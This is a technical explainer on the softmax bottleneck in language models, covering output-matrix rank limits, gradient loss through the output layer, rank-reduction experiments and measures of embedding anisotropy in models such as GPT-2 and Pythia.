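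A third experiment used ProtoQA, a set of questions with many acceptable answers. One question asks what people usually do before they leave for work, and 43% of the answers are about taking a shower. The experiment comes close to directly testing whether a model can spread its probability correctly over several plausible answers. The richer layer raised the score for the ten most frequent answers from 45.0 to 45.4, which is within the margin of error, and the score for the top three from 35.2 to 36.7. If the bottleneck seriously distorted plausible answers, the richer layer should have raised these scores more.

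### How many probabilities a hidden state can set

The argument that the limit is harmless starts with a single token. Godey and Artzi found that a hidden size of 2 is enough to produce any top probability. A simple construction shows why this is plausible. If the rows for all the tokens are evenly spaced around a circle, a hidden state that points at one token gives it the highest logit. When the hidden state has length zero, every token has the same probability. As it grows longer, the chosen token's probability rises smoothly towards 1, passing through every value in between.

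This construction would be useless in practice. With 49,152 tokens on a circle of radius 1, the hidden state needs a length of about 96 million to give one token a probability of 50%. The other 50% goes mostly to that token's neighbours on the circle, whether or not they fit the context. The result is about what the output layer can represent, and it covers only the top token.

*The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) is the main work on the most likely tokens. Basri and Jacobs prove that even a randomly initialised output matrix can give accurate probabilities to the top *m* tokens for fairly large *m*, and they report supporting experiments on random and trained matrices. They also derive upper bounds on how many probabilities any trained matrix can specify. The constraint equations already imply a bound of *D* + 1 tokens,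 because the probabilities of any *D* + 2 tokens must satisfy at least one equation.

*Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the idea of the proof for the case where *m* tokens should be equally likely:

1. Fill the output matrix with random numbers from a normal distribution and pick *m* tokens at random.
2. Find the shortest hidden state that gives all *m* tokens a logit of exactly 1. A closed formula exists for it.
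3. Show that all the other tokens very probably have logits below 1. The proof makes some simplifying assumptions at this point, though the result holds up in experiments.
4. Multiply the hidden state by a large number. The gap between the chosen tokens and the others grows in proportion, so the chosen tokens each approach a probability of 1/*m*.

A rough calculation, separate from Basri and Jacobs' own bounds, suggests how large *m* can be. If the random numbers have a variance of 1, the squared length of the hidden state in step 2 is about *m*/(*D* − *m*). The logits of the other tokens vary around zero with this variance, and the largest of them is about $\sqrt{2\ln V}$ standard deviations above zero. It stays below 1 if

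$$m < \frac{D}{1 + 2\ln V}$$

This gives about 34 tokens for the smallest GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257, and about 167 for a model with a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256. Once the gap is wide, giving the chosen tokens unequal probabilities requires only small adjustments to their logits. A random matrix of realistic size could therefore give the right probabilities to every next word that most readers would think of.

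### A toy network that learned a code

The proof requires a different matrix inversion for every set of tokens, and according to *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, a trained network probably wouldn't find hidden states this way. The post describes an experiment to see what a network might do instead. It used a network with one hidden layer, whose input was a weighted sum of vectors for a few randomly chosen tokens. The target output gave those tokens equal probabilities and all others zero.

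The trained network behaved much like a Bloom filter, a data structure that stores a set by giving each item a short list of positions and marking the positions of every item in the set. For example, if "toast" has positions 1 and 4 and "eggs" has positions 2 and 4, the set containing both has marks at 1, 2 and 4. A word passes the membership test if all its positions are marked. Words in the set always pass, but another word occasionally passes by accident, as "porridge" would if its positions were 1 and 2.

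In the toy network, each of a token's weights was close to one of two values, so the weights amounted to a list of marked positions. The input and output weights had exactly the same pattern. The hidden layer evened out the marks, so a position marked by two tokens counted about as much as a position marked by one. The errors also fitted this description. When all of an unrelated token's positions happened to be marked, the network gave that token the same probability as the correct ones. It gave much less to a token with one position unmarked.

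The standard formula for Bloom filters gives about 320 positions for storing 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 with a 1% chance of any false member. That is 32 per token, not far from the 23 dimensions per token in the calculation for random matrices. So a network can learn a practical way to give high probabilities to any short list of tokens in a narrow space. The post stresses that there is no evidence large language models use this method.

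### Tokens that can never come first

The bottleneck can also prevent a token from ever being the most likely one. This happens when its row lies inside the convex hull of the other rows, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In the three-token model with rows −1, 0 and 1, for example, the middle token's row lies between the other rows, so one of the other two tokens always has a logit at least as high.

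Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 public models for tokens that no hidden state can make the most likely. For each token, they first tried its own row of the output matrix as the hidden state. If another token scored higher, they reflected the hidden state across the plane on which the two tokens tie, and repeated this up to 2,500 times. If that failed, they used a linear program, which either finds a suitable hidden state or proves that none exists within the allowed range.

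None of the 7 language models, which included GPT-2 and BERT, had any such token, and the search took fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. Of the 143 translation models, 13 had some, and all 13 came from one family with a hidden size of 512. Most of the affected tokens were single characters or garbled fragments. Only two were word stems, and each came from a rare way of splitting the word. Grivas and colleagues expect no such tokens in random matrices with 10,000 tokens once the hidden size exceeds about 30.

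This paper and the one by Basri and Jacobs are better evidence that the bottleneck doesn't limit models in practice, though *Copy-Paste Language Models* cites both as evidence that it partly does. However, being able to rank each token first is a weak requirement. If four token embeddings form a parallelogram, the model can rank any of the four tokens first, but it cannot rank two at opposite corners above the other two.

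### Whether the errors fall on unlikely tokens

If a hidden state can fit the likely tokens, the remaining errors should fall mainly on unlikely ones. This could help explain why truncated sampling works. In this common method of generating text, the program discards all tokens below some probability before drawing one. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, suggest that language models perform well despite the bottleneck because truncation removes most of the resulting errors. This is a hypothesis, and the result they prove is more general.

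If a model never underestimates the log probability of any token by more than δ, it gives every token at least $e^{-\delta}$ times its true probability. Since the probabilities sum to 1, this limits how much is left over for any one token, so the model can overestimate a token's probability by at most $1 - e^{-\delta}$. If δ is 0.05, no token's probability is more than 4.9 percentage points too high. Discarding every token to which the model gives less than 5% therefore removes all tokens whose true probability is zero.

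The theorem holds whatever causes the errors, so it does not show that the bottleneck causes them or that they fall on unlikely tokens. The guarantee is also weak unless δ is small. With δ = 0.7, the program would have to discard every token with a probability below 50%. Finally, a threshold cannot separate plausible tokens from implausible ones if the model ranks them in the wrong order. After the word "Taylor", for example, the largest GPT-2 gives some implausible tokens higher probabilities than some plausible ones.

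Finlayson and colleagues therefore propose a second test that uses the output matrix. It assumes that the model has found the best hidden state, so that its prediction and the true distribution have the same average token row. If every distribution with this average row gives a token a positive probability, the token must be possible. In the parallelogram example, a prediction of 25% for each word has the same average row as an even split between "king" and "woman" or between "queen" and "man". The test cannot show that any of the four words is possible, because either split might be the true distribution. Where an exact parallelogram exists, the bottleneck therefore affects the likely tokens, and cutting off the unlikely ones does not help.

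### What the output layer allows and what the network finds

The two sides study different sets of tokens. The proof sketched above covers random tokens with random rows, which almost never form parallelograms. Plausible next words are usually related, and training gives related words related rows. So a matrix might handle nearly every random set of 30 tokens and still fail on the pair "king" and "woman".

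However, GPT-2's own outputs show that its parallelograms are far from exact. In the sentence about Paris and Germany, the trained softmax model gave 89.3% to "Paris", 4.5% to "France" and 3.3% to "Germany". Only 2.9% remains for "Berlin" and everything else. The product for Paris and Germany is therefore at least 22 times the product for France and Berlin, when an exact parallelogram would make them equal. The perplexities point the same way. An exact parallelogram would keep the perplexity of an even choice between opposite corners at 4 or higher, and the softmax model scored 3.30 on common capitals and 2.95 on family words. (The few words that span several tokens make this comparison inexact.)

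The bottleneck would also cause a different mistake from the one GPT-2 made. If the rows for the four places formed an exact parallelogram, the best hidden state would spread the probability evenly over all four, but GPT-2 put nearly all of it on "Paris". The average row, weighted by GPT-2's probabilities, is close to the row for "Paris", when it should be halfway between the rows for "Paris" and "Germany". So a better hidden state was available for the same frozen output matrix, but the network did not produce it. A mixture of softmaxes may make good predictions easier to find even if a single softmax could have represented them.

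*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) separates the two problems on real text. Izzo took about 84,000 contexts from the training data of the Pythia models, a family of open language models with up to 12 billion parameters, and counted which tokens followed each context. He then fitted a free hidden state of 2,560 numbers to each context and one output matrix shared by all of them. The hidden states are the same size as in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, but the fit doesn't include the rest of the network.

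Izzo measured the fit by total variation, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike the squared error in log probabilities, this measure depends mostly on errors on likely tokens. The free hidden states matched the real frequencies far better than any of the trained models did, including the one with 12 billion parameters. A layer of this width could therefore represent these distributions much more accurately than the trained models did.

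The comparison favours the free fit in some ways. The Pythia models made about 300 billion predictions in training, and Izzo notes that a larger sample of contexts might need a higher rank. Half the contexts also had an entropy below 0.24, so one token nearly always followed, which makes their distributions easy to fit.

Among contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times, the trained models did worst where many tokens could follow. For the largest model, the rank correlation between the entropy of the real distribution and the size of the error was 0.81. One example is a fragment of Java code that declares a text variable and stops before its name. It occurred 14,151 times, with an entropy of 5.74. The model's prediction had an entropy of 6.91, and 79% of its probability was misplaced. This is a failure to represent uncertainty, in the direction that the bottleneck predicts. But such errors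 were smaller in longer contexts, with a correlation of −0.70 between length and error. The output layer is the same for long and short contexts, which suggests that much of the error comes from the layers that compute the hidden state.

### A linear program for any set of tokens

Anyone with a model's weights can check whether the output layer is to blame in a particular case. The linear program of Grivas and colleagues asks whether one token can come first, and it extends easily to a chosen set *S* of *m* tokens with target probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$. The unknowns are the hidden state *h* and a margin *t*:

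$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise } & t \\
\text{subject to } & (w_i - w_1)\cdot h = \log(p_i/p_1) && \text{for every token } i \text{ in } S \\
& (w_1 - w_v)\cdot h \geq t && \text{for every token } v \text{ outside } S \\
& -B \leq h_j \leq B && \text{for every entry of } h
\end{aligned}
$$

The first condition sets the ratios between the chosen tokens' probabilities. The second keeps every other token's logit at least *t* below the first token's. The third stops the program from using enormous hidden states like those in the circle construction. If the model adds a fixed bias to each logit, the first two conditions must include the differences between these biases.

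If "king" and "woman" have equal probabilities and the parallelogram is exact, *t* is at most 0, so "queen" or "man" must be at least as likely as each of them. If the parallelogram is inexact, *t* can be at most half of *h* · ε. Giving "king" and "woman" 40% each and "queen" and "man" 1% each requires *h* · ε to be about 7.4.

The whole test has five steps:

1. Choose cases in which the right probabilities are known, at least roughly. Ambiguous templates work, as do contexts that occur thousands of times in the training data. Add random sets of tokens of the same size for comparison.
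2. Run the model on ordinary text and record the range of its hidden states. Use this range for *B*. Most current models rescale the hidden state just before the output layer, so very long ones never occur.
3. Solve the program. With a large vocabulary, it is quicker to start with a few hundred outside tokens, compute all the logits for the solution, add the tokens that break the second condition, and solve again until none do.
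4. Compute the softmax for the solution and add up the probability outside *S*. In GPT-2's vocabulary, a margin of 14.5 below a token with 40% guarantees that all the outside tokens together get no more than about 1%. A smaller margin is often enough, because most tokens fall well below it.
5. If the program fails, look at the dual weights, which most solvers report along with the solution. They show which outside tokens block the target. In the jester's sentence they would be "queen" and "man".

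When the program fails, we can measure the resulting loss by keeping the output matrix fixed and searching for the hidden state with the lowest log loss on the target probabilities. This problem is convex, so ordinary gradient descent reaches the best value. The difference between that value and the entropy of the target is the loss due to the output layer. Any further loss in the model's real prediction comes from its hidden state.

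## Checking whether the output layer slows learning

In the sentence about Paris and Germany, GPT-2 failed to produce a better hidden state that its output matrix allowed. The trained Pythia models also did worse than Izzo's free hidden states. Godey and Artzi suggest this happens because training corrects a network through its output matrix, and a narrow matrix passes on only a small part of the correction.

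### What training sends back through the output matrix

Networks learn by gradient descent. The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each number in the model went up slightly, and each training step moves the numbers slightly in the opposite direction. For the logits of one context, the gradient is the model's probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the token that came next, so it has *V* entries. Multiplying it by $W^\top$ gives the gradient for the hidden state, which has only *D* entries, and all the earlier layers learn from those.

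In the three-token model with rows −1, 0 and 1, a hidden state of *h* = 1 gives the probabilities 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. If the middle token comes next, the logit gradient is (0.090, −0.755, 0.665), so gradient descent on the logits themselves would raise the middle one and lower the other two. The gradient for *h* is −0.090 + 0.665 = 0.575, so training makes *h* smaller, which raises the first logit, lowers the third and leaves the middle one at zero. The rest of the logit gradient points along (1, −2, 1), and no change in *h* can move the logits in that direction. The length of this part is 92% of the full gradient's length.

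The gradient of 0.575 with respect to *h* is still exact. Lowering *h* by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.00575, and no information about how the loss depends on *h* has been lost. The remaining 92% of the logit gradient also affects training, because the update to *W* uses all of it. Here that update raises the middle token's row above zero, so the hidden state can then influence that token's logit.

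### The rank of a single step

Godey and Artzi's theoretical argument concerns many contexts at once. The table of logits has rank at most *D* both before and after a training step, so the change between the two has rank at most 2*D*. (Mixtures of softmaxes face a similar limit, since their gradient also has to pass through *D* numbers per context.)

Godey and Artzi compare this change with the one that would lower the loss fastest if training could set every logit freely. That ideal change follows the table of errors, the predicted probabilities minus the observed frequencies, whose rank is close to *V*. The proof is short:

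1. Find the tokens that are the only observed continuation of at least one context. In a large collection of text, this probably covers most of the vocabulary.
2. Choose one such context for each of these tokens, and keep only the rows for those contexts and the columns for those tokens.
3. In each row, the entry for the token that occurred is negative and all the others are positive.
4. A complete row sums to zero. Dropping columns removes only positive entries, so the negative entry now outweighs all the others in its row combined.
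5. A square table with this property has full rank. If no columns were dropped, the rank is *V* − 1.

So no step can match the ideal change, and the singular values beyond the first 2*D* set a lower bound on the mismatch. In a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, reproducing 99.9% of the logit gradient for 500,000 tokens took about 30,000 components, while reproducing 70% took fewer than 1,000.

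This proof doesn't establish whether gradient descent takes a slow route to the best predictions the model can reach. The difference between *any* two logit tables that a model can produce has rank at most 2*D*, so even a single jump to the best reachable table would differ from the error table by at least the same minimum amount. The theorem therefore follows from what the layer can represent.

### How much of the gradient is lost

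Godey and Artzi measured how much of the logit gradient is lost before it reaches the hidden state in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3. The lost part had 95% to 99% of the full gradient's norm (its length). The lost and surviving parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the full gradient. The surviving part therefore still has 31% of the full length when the lost part has 95%, and 14% when the lost part has 99%. This agrees with the cosine similarity of 0.1 to 0.3 that they found between the full gradient and the surviving part.

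The percentages depend almost entirely on *D* and *V*. A random output matrix would lose a share of about $\sqrt{1 - D/V}$, which is 99.2% for the smallest GPT-2 and 98.4% for a model with a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256. *Copy-Paste Language Models*, a later paper by Godey and Artzi, repeats the measurement on a model with 135 million parameters and reports a loss of over 99%, where the formula gives 99.4%. Because a random matrix would produce similar percentages, they are weak evidence about how well a trained model learns.

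Godey and Artzi also measured the effect on the loss directly. They changed the logits for 1,024 tokens either along the full gradient or along the path the logits take when the hidden states follow their own gradient. For the same total change in the logits, the second method lowered the loss by orders of magnitude less. But the first method moves each context's logits independently towards a known answer, which no network with shared layers could do.

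Equal changes in the logits can also change the predictions by different amounts. Somasundaram, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a First-Principles Update Geometry for the Language-Model Head* that adding the same vector to every row of *W* changes no probabilities, however large the vector is. They trained models of 190 to 640 million parameters with an update rule for *W* that ignores such shared shifts. By the end of training, its steps were 45 to 60 times smaller than those of the standard method, measured by the largest difference between the changes to any two rows. The final loss was at most 0.0153 higher than with the standard method, so the size of the updates to this layer is evidently a poor guide to how much a model learns.

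### Eight models with narrower output layers

In the main experiment, Godey and Artzi trained eight language models of about 2 billion parameters on about 11 billion tokens of educational web text. All eight have six layers of width 4,096 and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The models differ only in the output matrix, which the researchers built as a product of two narrower matrices to set its rank. They then tested the models on standard tasks and on LAMBADA, where a model must predict the last word of a passage.

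| Rank of the output matrix | Average task score (%) | Perplexity on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 41.4 | 406.6 |
| 64 | 43.9 | 129.7 |
| 128 | 44.9 | 73.2 |
| 256 | 47.2 | 47.9 |
| 512 | 47.7 | 43.3 |
| 1,024 | 48.5 | 38.1 |
| 2,048 | 48.9 | 37.6 |
| 4,096 | 49.4 | 37.3 |

The model with rank 4,096 needed only 700 million tokens to reach the final loss of the model with rank 32, which is the basis for the claim that the bottleneck can slow learning 16-fold. But a rank of 32 is far below the hidden size of any practical language model, and most of the improvement in the table comes before rank 256. Doubling the rank from 2,048 to 4,096 adds about half a point to the average score.

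Godey and Artzi, in *Gradient Bottleneck*, the page for the released models, attribute every difference between them to the gradient, since the earlier layers are identical. That doesn't follow, because a rank-32 matrix also restricts the distributions that the model can represent. An older experiment shows that this restriction matters by itself. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, froze several trained models and fitted new output matrices of limited rank to their hidden states. Predictions became noticeably worse below a rank of about 1,000, regardless of the model's size. The frozen layers received no gradient at all, so a compressed gradient cannot have caused this. (Those layers had learned to work with a wider matrix, which may exaggerate the effect.)

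### Restricting the gradient alone

*Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) separates the two causes more directly. One set of models has an output matrix of reduced rank, as in the 2-billion-parameter experiment. The other set computes its logits with the ordinary matrix and updates that matrix normally, but the gradient passed back to the hidden state has reduced rank. The table gives the increase in log loss relative to ordinary training, averaged over five runs.

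| Model | Rank kept | Only the gradient restricted | Whole output matrix restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes, width 32 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| Bytes, width 32 | 8 | 0.080 | 0.183 |
| Bytes, width 32 | 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| 8,192 tokens, width 96 | 48 | 0.059 | 0.180 |

Restricting the gradient alone accounted for 33% to 69% of the damage, so the gradient probably caused some, but not all, of the slowdown in Godey and Artzi's models. Murugan cautions that the experiment removes directions that ordinary training does pass on, so the damage doesn't show that a model would benefit from the directions it never receives.

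In another test, Murugan kept the exact gradient for the hidden state and removed the supposedly lost part from the update to the output matrix *W*. The loss rose by 0.625, more than in any other test on the byte model, which shows that the "lost" part is useful for training *W*.

Murugan also gave the byte model up to 4,096 possible outputs, although only the original 256 ever occurred, and the loss stayed the same. This is weaker evidence, because a model soon learns to give the unused outputs almost no probability, and they then contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Even the largest of these models is tiny, with 2.26 million parameters, and it reached a perplexity of only about 390 after training on 1.23 million tokens. The ratio between the two kinds of damage could be quite different in a model with billions of parameters.

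### A language of repeated symbols

Godey and Artzi designed their other experiment to rule out representation as a cause. In their artificial language, SpamLang, each sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol 64 times, so after the first position the model only has to copy. A narrow output layer can represent this because each context has a single right answer. They trained a network with a hidden size of 576 and 106 million non-embedding parameters on vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. It learned the small vocabularies easily and failed on the largest.

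Murugan objects that the amount of data per symbol changed too. Training covered 640,000 sequences, or 625 per symbol in the smallest vocabulary and 4.9 in the largest. The 64 repetitions within a sequence add little because they all contain the same information. To demonstrate this, Murugan trained a simple model to map each symbol to a fixed partner, with 128 training positions per symbol in every run. Accuracy was 100% when these positions came from 128 separate sequences of length 1, but 26.6% when they came from two sequences of length 64.

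This is a serious confound, though it may not fully explain the result. Murugan's task requires the model to memorise a partner for every symbol, while SpamLang requires only copying. Godey and Artzi also tried sharing the same vectors between the input and output layers, which made little difference. A network with shared vectors could copy a symbol absent from its training data by passing the input vector through to the output, so scarce data alone doesn't explain why it didn't learn to do this. A decisive version of the experiment would keep the number of sequences per symbol fixed as the vocabulary grows.

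### A second path for the gradient

*Copy-Paste Language Models* tries to bypass the output matrix by adding a second output layer, which predicts the next token by pointing to an earlier position in the context. This layer chooses among a few thousand positions at most, so the gradient loses much less of its norm passing through it. On SpamLang with 512,000 symbols, the ordinary model reached 34% accuracy, while the model with the second layer solved the task. This result is hard to interpret because a layer built for copying would do well on a copying task regardless of how much of the gradient was lost.

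The results on ordinary text are more informative. In a model with 135 million parameters, the copying layer lowered the log loss by 0.031, but by only 0.008 when Godey and Artzi blocked its gradient from reaching the earlier layers. In a model that reads single bytes, whose vocabulary of 257 is smaller than its hidden size, the copying layer did not improve the loss. With the copying layer, models with 1.7 billion parameters also became better at predicting tokens that they did not copy, which suggests that their earlier layers had learned more.

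These results fit the gradient explanation, but other explanations are possible. Blocking the gradient also stops the earlier layers from learning to produce hidden states that are useful for copying, and the blocked model used its copying layer much less. Copying a byte may also help less than copying a token. Both tests used a single run per model and come from the researchers who proposed the bottleneck, so an independent replication at this scale would be useful.

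The 1.7-billion-parameter models with ordinary attention reached the final loss of their standard counterparts 1.25 times faster, which is a more realistic guide to the possible gain. A better path might achieve more, but attempts to build one have mostly failed. Godey and Artzi tried making the columns of *W* more nearly perpendicular, penalising misaligned updates, and sending the gradient back through a different matrix, but all three slowed learning. Murugan tried several extra routes for the missing signal, and none reliably beat ordinary training with a well-chosen learning rate.

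### Small models that get worse late in training

The idea that the output layer interferes with training grew out of an earlier observation that some small language models get worse towards the end of training, a problem called saturation. Godey and colleagues found it in the Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, whose hidden sizes range from 128 to 1,024. The 160-million-parameter model, with a hidden size of 768, scored 79.6% on a set of science questions at its best checkpoint and 73.4% at its last.

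In the models with up to 160 million parameters, the output matrix changed abruptly at about the same time. Its singular values had been growing more equal, but then one came to dominate. The last layer's hidden states also became strongly anisotropic. Godey and colleagues attributed saturation to the mismatch between a small hidden size and the high rank of language. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024), another study of the Pythia models, cautions that the causes of saturation are still poorly understood.

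Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, then found a counterexample. They trained a 14-million-parameter model in the style of OLMo, another open family, and matched it to the smallest Pythia model except in the arrangement of the attention layers. Pythia's loss rose late in training as the effective rank of its output matrix, a measure of how evenly the singular values are spread, fell sharply. The matched model showed neither change. When they trained it with less data and a smaller batch size, its effective rank did fall to a low level, but its loss still didn't rise. So neither a small hidden size nor a low effective rank is enough to cause saturation. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that Pythia's attention design is the cause, but they have not tested this.

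### Slow learning is a different fault from poor calibration

These experiments measured loss, perplexity and accuracy, but not calibration. Calibration is separate from accuracy, so a model that learns slowly can still be well calibrated. For example, a model that has learned only how common each token is would have a very high log loss but perfect calibration. Further training could make it much more accurate, and its calibration could get worse or stay the same.

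The eight released models, one for each rank, allow a direct test because they all have checkpoints at about 5, 8.5 and 11 billion tokens. Anyone can compute each model's ECE on the same text, along with the difference between its average entropy and its log loss. An entropy below the loss indicates overconfidence. Comparing models at the same number of tokens would show the total effect of a narrower output matrix. Comparing checkpoints with different ranks but nearly equal losses would remove the effect of slower learning, so any remaining difference in calibration would have another cause.

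## Measuring anisotropy and deciding whether it matters

The hidden states of the small Pythia models became strongly anisotropic at about the time the models' scores began to fall. Whether this could have affected their probabilities depends on the kind of anisotropy. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) distinguishes between vectors that all point in similar directions and vectors whose variance lies mostly along a few axes. Either kind can occur without the other, and only the second can reduce what the output layer can represent.

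### Four measures that disagree

The most common measure of anisotropy is the mean cosine similarity over many pairs of vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A second measure is the length of the mean vector.

The third measure is effective rank, which describes how evenly the singular values are spread. It is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after each is divided by their sum. Ten equal singular values give an effective rank of 10, and one dominant value gives a result close to 1.

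The fourth is an isotropy score between 0 and 1, where 1 means an even spread:

$$I = \frac{\min_c Z(c)}{\max_c Z(c)}, \qquad Z(c) = \sum_v \exp(w_v \cdot c)$$

Here *c* ranges over the unit-length principal directions of the vectors. The table shows all four measures for small sets of vectors.

| Set | Vectors | Mean cosine | Length of mean | Effective rank | Effective rank after subtracting the mean | Isotropy score |
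|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) | −0.33 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Shifted cross | (4, 0), (3, 1), (2, 0), (3, −1) | 0.93 | 3 | 1.62 | 2.00 | 0.05 |
| Stretched cross | (3, 0), (0, 0.1), (−3, 0), (0, −0.1) | −0.33 | 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.18 |
| Large cross | (120, 0), (20, 100), (−80, 0), (20, −100) | −0.32 | 20 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

(The lowest possible mean cosine for four vectors is −0.33. For a large vocabulary with evenly spread rows it would be close to 0.)

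Mean cosine similarity detects the shifted cross but not the stretched one, which has lost nearly all of its second dimension. The large cross scores worst of the four on both the length of the mean and the isotropy score, although its shift is small compared with its size. Only the effective rank after subtracting the mean distinguishes the stretched cross from the other three.

A short formula explains the blind spot of the cosine. Scale each of *n* vectors to length 1 and call their average $\bar u$. Then

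$$\text{mean cosine} = \frac{n\,\|\bar u\|^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

For a large vocabulary, mean cosine similarity is approximately $\|\bar u\|^2$, so it measures only how strongly the vectors share one direction.

A single entry can create such a shared direction. If two vectors each have 767 entries chosen at random from 1 and −1, plus a last entry of 50, their cosine similarity is about 0.77, even though their first 767 entries are unrelated. Real models have entries like this. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (Ding, Martinkus and colleagues, 2021) cites findings that almost all of BERT's vectors have large values in the same two places, and *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2024) describes a few such "outlier dimensions" as typical of large language models.

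### From the narrow cone to recent models

Gao, He and colleagues (2019) began the modern discussion with *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. They trained a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, to translate English into German. The model used weight tying, which means that the same matrix served for both input and output. When they projected the matrix's rows onto two dimensions, the words lay in a narrow cone, and the cosine similarity was positive for almost every pair. Vectors from Word2Vec, an older method for learning word meanings, spread out around the origin. Gao and colleagues concluded that the cone limits what the model can express.

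Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, instead measured the vectors that a network computes for words in context. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8. It then rose steeply, reaching almost 1 in the last layer.

A 2021 correction by Biś and colleagues changes how both results should be read. They showed that most of the anisotropy in embeddings is a common shift away from the origin, as *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) recounts. The embeddings are spread almost evenly around their own mean, so they resemble the shifted cross rather than the stretched one.

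More recent models vary a great deal. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, compared the input embeddings of six models:

| Model | Mean cosine | Length of mean |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Shravan describes GPT-OSS-120B as about 60 times more anisotropic than the next model, leaving aside the small SmolLM2. That ratio compares the lengths of the mean embeddings, which depend on the scale of the vectors. By cosine similarity, GPT-OSS-120B ranks only fourth, with a mean of 0.05. At that value, scaling every embedding to unit length and averaging them gives a vector of length 0.22, so if all the original embeddings had the same length, it would be about 98. The model seems to have long vectors with a modest shift relative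 to their length, although a minority of very long vectors could produce the same figures.

These figures describe the output matrix only in models with weight tying. Shravan lists GPT-OSS-120B as one of them, but that is worth confirming in the released weights before applying the figures to its output layer.

The rows of the output matrix and the hidden states also need separate measurements. In 108 small OLMo-style models, Kulkarni and colleagues found low cosine similarity among the last layer's hidden states, whatever the geometry of the output matrix. The extreme cosine similarity in GPT-2's last layer therefore doesn't generalize to all models.

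### Rare tokens and the optimiser

Explanations for the shared mean of the rows start from the gradient. Suppose the breakfast model gives "toast", "eggs" and "porridge" probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the next token is "toast". The gradients for their rows are then −0.335*h*, 0.245*h* and 0.090*h*. A training step moves each row against its gradient, so the row for "toast" moves towards the hidden state *h* and the other two move away from it.

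Most tokens are rare, so training pushes their rows away from nearly every hidden state. Gao and colleagues prove that if a token never occurs and some direction has a negative dot product with every hidden state, the token's row keeps growing along such a direction without limit. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states does not contain the origin. Rare tokens behave similarly, and because training pushes their rows away from the same hidden states, the rows end up close together.

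In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) tested whether rare tokens make the other embeddings less isotropic, using a six-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. When they froze the rows of the rarest fifth of the vocabulary at their starting values, the isotropy score of the whole matrix rose from 0.293 to 0.739. The score for the frequent tokens alone also rose, from 0.426 to 0.840, so training the rare rows had been making the frequent rows less isotropic. Total perplexity was almost the same (20.77 without freezing, 20.78 with it), but the frozen tokens became much harder to predict.

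Yu and colleagues then split the gradient of a rare row into parts and traced most of the damage to the part that pushes the row away from the hidden states of common tokens. In a separate set of runs, weakening that push in proportion to a token's rarity raised the isotropy score from 0.377 to 0.813. Perplexity on rare tokens fell from 438.67 to 75.39, while total perplexity stayed at 15.51. This change affected probabilities, but it moved rare rows relative to common ones, which removing a shared shift does not do.

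But the push cannot fully explain the shift. The three gradients in the breakfast example add up to zero, as they always do, because the probabilities sum to 1, so plain gradient descent never moves the mean row. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk point to Adam, the standard optimiser for language models. Adam divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, known as the second moment. They found that this average is roughly proportional to a token's frequency, so a token that is one-ninth as common takes steps about three times as large for the same gradient.

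Suppose Adam triples the step for "porridge" and leaves the other two unchanged. The updates are then 0.335*h*, −0.245*h* and −0.270*h*. They sum to −0.180*h*, so the mean row moves away from the hidden state.

To test the explanation, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk built Coupled Adam, which replaces the separate second moments of the token rows with their average over the vocabulary. In a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, Coupled Adam reduced the length of the mean row from 82% to 3% of a typical row's length. In their largest model, with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens, it reduced this only from 41% to 14%. They suspect that weight tying causes the remaining shift but did not test this.

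Token frequency affects the spread of embeddings as well as their mean. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tracked input embeddings through the later part of training and found that the vectors of frequent tokens stayed closer to their average positions. The correlation between log frequency and distance from the average position was about −0.5 in the Pythia and SmolLM2 families. It was much weaker in EuroBERT, which is trained to fill in missing words and uses data that is more evenly balanced across languages. Bernas and colleagues argue that this concentration hides the curved parts of the space that the vectors occupy and leads training to amplify a few flat directions.

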